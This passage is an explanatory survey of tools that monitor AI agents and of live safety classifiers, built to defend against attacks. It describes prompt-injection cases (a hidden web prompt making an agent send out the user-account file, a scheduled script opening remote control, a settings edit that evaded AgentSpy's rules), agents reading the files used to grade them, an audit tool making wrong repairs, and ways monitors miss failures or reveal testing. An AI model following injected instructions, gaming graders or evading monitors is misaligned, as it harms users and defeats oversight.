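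2. Other probes record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to another computer. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the programs descended from it.
3. AgentSight links replies to events using three clues: whether the program descends from the agent, whether the event followed a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the event.
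4. A second language model reads the combined record, explains what happened and gives a confidence score. The agent does not wait for it.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to send an outside server a system file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake, and the second model recognised the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked as a team, and some were held up because others had locked the files they needed. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the tool misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

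The reported overhead of under 3 per cent is an average over three tasks, each run three times with the recorder and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, a newer agent and a different machine. They also measured their own recorder, AgentLoupe. The table shows how much longer each task took with each recorder.

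| Task | AgentSight, 2025 | AgentSight, 2026 | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight agree, but the figures for individual tasks differ by one to two and a half points. Some of that difference is probably chance. AgentLoupe, for instance, appeared to make compiling 0.1 per cent faster with one feature switched off, although recording a process cannot speed it up.

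A delay of a few per cent rarely matters for a coding agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the language model. It could matter for an agent that controls a machine with strict deadlines, and engineers might prefer hardware tracing in that case. These experiments measured only time. A test of whether the recorder is neutral would also compare what the agent did with and without it.

### Actions that outlast the agent

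AgentSight can fail to link an action to the agent that set it up if the agent does not carry it out itself. In Bao and colleagues' example, an attacker gets an agent to schedule a script to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The scheduler's process does not descend from the agent's, and an hour is far outside the time window, so AgentSight does not connect the break-in with the request that caused it.

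AgentLoupe keeps the connection by numbering each exchange with the model and storing the number in the kernel. When the agent writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the number to the file and to any program that later opens it. In a test of the scheduled attack, following the numbers led back to the original request. This bookkeeping accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead.

These labels can also spread too far. If a labelled program writes to a file that many others read, most of the machine's activity may soon carry the same label. AgentLoupe limits this by assigning a new label to each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how many links are wrong or missing.

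*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for programs and files but does not read the model's messages. Its recorder slowed the tested workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. It can show that a file came from the agent, but not which request led the agent to write it.

### AgentSpy's separate machine

AgentSpy runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. Every run starts from the same state, so researchers can compare repeated runs. They can also let an attack finish without endangering the user's computer. A sandbox that blocks the first bad step would keep them from seeing the later ones.

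Bühler and colleagues summarise each run by the commands it used, the files it opened and the computers it contacted. They ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models, then compared sets of runs of the same task with sets that included a different task. Runs in the same-task sets were more alike in 92.2 per cent of comparisons. This shows that the summaries reflect something about the task, though telling two very different tasks apart is a fairly easy test.

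The summaries also revealed behaviour that checks of the final answer had missed. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two researchers inspected these combinations and found that:

- in 16 of them (18 per cent), the agent did something unrelated to the task, most often contacting a service that the task did not call for;
- in six of those 16 (7 per cent of the total), it read the files used to grade it, always with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash;
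- in 15 (17 per cent), it reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task.

Ignoring the guidance can be acceptable, since a task may have several good solutions. Reading the grading files is more serious, because a passing score may then be weak evidence of the agent's ability.

For security, AgentSpy checks system calls against fixed rules. It raises an alert if the agent reads private keys or passwords, changes files outside its workspace, runs a program from an untrusted place, gains extra privileges or contacts an unapproved computer. Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 25 runs, and the agent carried them out in 18. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without malicious behaviour. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

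All four misses involved the same attack. The script added an attacker's address to the settings that specify where the agent can send its code. The settings file was inside the permitted workspace, and the agent never sent anything to the address, so no rule applied. A complete record of system calls therefore does not guarantee detection, because somebody still has to know which permitted actions are dangerous.

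AgentSpy's effect on speed is less certain than AgentSight's. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks ten times with the recording tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the typical run was faster with the tools on, which must be chance. Running times varied so much that ten runs per condition could detect only a large slowdown. Detecting differences of the size they observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

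The virtual machine protects the user's computer but still has internet access. During a citation-checking task, the agents queried live websites, which is how Anthropic's evaluations affected outsiders. The system-call recorder also runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that lists the running programs might find it and suspect it is being tested.

### The recorder as a target

A tool that reads an agent's decrypted messages is valuable to an intruder. Anyone who took it over could read the passwords and customer records passing between the agent and the model, or delete the evidence of a break-in.

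Linux checks each eBPF program before loading it and rejects any it cannot show to be free of endless loops and invalid memory access. This guards against errors like the one that let CrowdStrike's sensor crash Windows. But Cui and colleagues caution that the checks are not an absolute security boundary. Their design assumes that nobody has tampered with the kernel or the privileged program that loads the recorder.

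AgentSight's second language model is another weak point because the web pages and files it reads may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. AgentSpy's fixed rules avoid this problem because they respond only to system calls. Operators can limit the damage from a compromised recorder by sending its records to another machine immediately, and by leaving out the text of messages when file names and addresses are enough.

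### An audit tool that made its own repairs

A recorder or audit tool is even more dangerous when it can change the system it watches. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on language models that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest. An audit tool compared the list of jobs that should exist with the actual schedule and corrected any differences itself. A bug in how it matched entries put a duplicate into the schedule, which kept coming back. After three incidents, the operators limited the tool to reporting differences, under the read-only rule quoted in the first section.

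That rule seems to conflict with the experiments on agent teams, in which a safety lead helped partly because it could make repairs. Operators can follow the rule and still allow repairs by separating the two jobs, so that a bug in the audit produces a wrong report instead of a wrong change. The audit reports a fault, and a different program or person, with its own permissions and checks, decides whether to repair it.

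*Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu's follow-up study from October 2026, tests a new observer built under this rule. The observer reads the assistant's reports to its owner and looks for errors that a language model has turned into believable text. In one earlier incident, a bug filled a job's input with error messages, and the model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face that never happened. Software tests had missed such failures, and the owner had found about 70 per cent of all silent failures by reading the output.

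The observer first applies five fixed rules, such as that a news digest should not contain error codes. If a report breaks a rule, a language model examines the report and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that does not appear in the report. On stored examples, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of the four sound reports, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no trace in the text the observer reads, so it could not have caught them.

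People who build a monitor may be too ready to decide that it works. Wu therefore wrote down the criteria for putting the observer into full use before looking at the trial data, and the rules for analysing the next stage before reading the data from that stage. An early false alarm led to a correction. The observer then raised no alerts during a 26-day trial in which its findings had no effect, or in the 12 usable days of full operation that followed.

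With no alerts, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is zero divided by zero, so the study reports it as undefined. Twelve days without alerts could mean that there were no failures or that the observer missed them. The criteria allowed promotion after a trial without alerts, so the observer went into full use without having caught any live failures.

An observer can corrupt its own evidence without affecting the system it observes. The observer in this study had ten failures of its own. For about two months, its automated tests wrote about three invented results a day into the real performance history. On its first day of full operation, it wrongly reported that its findings affected the system's quality scores.

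Wu designed, ran and judged both the assistant and its observer, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and no outsider checked the classification of the incidents. Wu expects the same types of failure in similar systems but does not claim that they will occur at the same rates. The case for a read-only audit is stronger than three incidents on one Mac would suggest, because any tool that can make changes can make wrong ones, though it is unknown how often that happens elsewhere.

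### When a monitor changes the arithmetic

A read-only monitor can still affect a language model if both use the same server. To save time, a server processes requests from several users in one batch. The batch size changes how the chip divides up its calculations, and therefore the order in which it adds numbers.

The order of additions matters because computers round. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such a difference can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely words, so that the model picks a different word and bases the rest of its text on it.

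Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured the effect. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model that was set to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

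The experiment did not include a monitor. But a monitor that sends its own requests to the server changes the load, which determines the batch size, so it could change the agent's next command without ever contacting the agent. As with probes in flight software, switching the monitor on could hide the failure under investigation. There is no obvious reason why this would make the agent more or less dangerous on average, and most deployed models already choose their words partly at random. The main harm is probably to debugging and to investigations that need an exact replay.

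The fix is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55. An improved component reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than the original time. The researchers had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built the method into SGLang, software for running language models.

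Running the monitor's model on a separate server requires extra hardware but removes the monitor's influence on the batch. Other users' requests would still vary, so the agent's output would still not be repeatable. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, advise operators to log how the server was handling requests, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether a replay should match the original.

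### How live classifiers became cheaper

Safety classifiers that screen every exchange with a model used to need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a set that blocks attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, that first version needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

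The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could disguise a dangerous answer with code words that only the question explained. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this reduced serious vulnerabilities per attempt by a factor of 2.2 but increased computation by 50 per cent.

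The latest version reduces the added computation to about 1 per cent by working in two stages. A probe first checks activations that the model computes anyway while writing an answer. The system then sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier, which needs more computation. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability.

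The added computation stays low only while the first stage rarely finds something suspicious. If the second stage adds 50 per cent to the computation for an exchange and runs on 1 per cent of exchanges, it adds 0.5 per cent overall. If an attack or a change in users' habits raised that share to 40 per cent, the second stage would add 20 per cent. An operator therefore needs spare capacity for such a surge, as Waymo did for its remote assistants.

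The overhead of more than 20 per cent cited in the first section is therefore out of date, at least for this kind of check. But only a company that runs the model itself can read its activations. And because the classifiers look for dangerous information in text, they do not replace a record of which files an agent deletes.

### Recording only part of the activity

Recorders can produce more data than anyone can store or read. Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest sampling, recording in more detail when something unusual happens, and keeping only selected traces.

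Random sampling works well for common faults. If an operator keeps a share s of all runs and a fault occurs in k of them, the chance of recording it at least once is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 1 per cent of runs sampled, a fault that occurs in 500 runs will almost certainly appear in the sample, but one that occurs in ten runs has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing. Sampling whole runs is also better than sampling single events, because an investigator needs the steps in between to connect a request with its result.

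Even recording whole runs may not be enough. In another of Bao and colleagues' tests, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file in one session, and an agent in a later, unrelated session read the file and followed the instruction. A 1 per cent sample of sessions would include both only once in 10,000 such cases.

Sampling part of a document can also create false alarms. Wu's observer once read only the first 2,000 characters of a long report and concluded that the report had been cut off in the middle of a word, when the observer itself had cut it there. The observer now marks the gap and tells the language model that part of the text is missing.

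Recording triggered by an anomaly keeps the rare runs that look suspicious, but it misses whatever the trigger does not detect. AgentSpy's rules would not have started a recording when the script changed the agent's code settings, and a failure that passes Wu's five rules never reaches the language model. The recording may also start too late to include the cause. A buffer that always holds the last few minutes, like the one on Pathfinder, helps with sudden faults but not with an instruction planted the week before. If many agents fail at once, detailed recording starts everywhere when the machines are busiest, as happened with Cloudflare's error reports.

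The two methods work better together. An operator who keeps full details only of flagged runs, as suggested earlier for the bank, can also fully record a small random sample of the rest. By checking that sample, the operator can estimate how many faults the trigger misses, which can't be estimated from the flagged runs alone.
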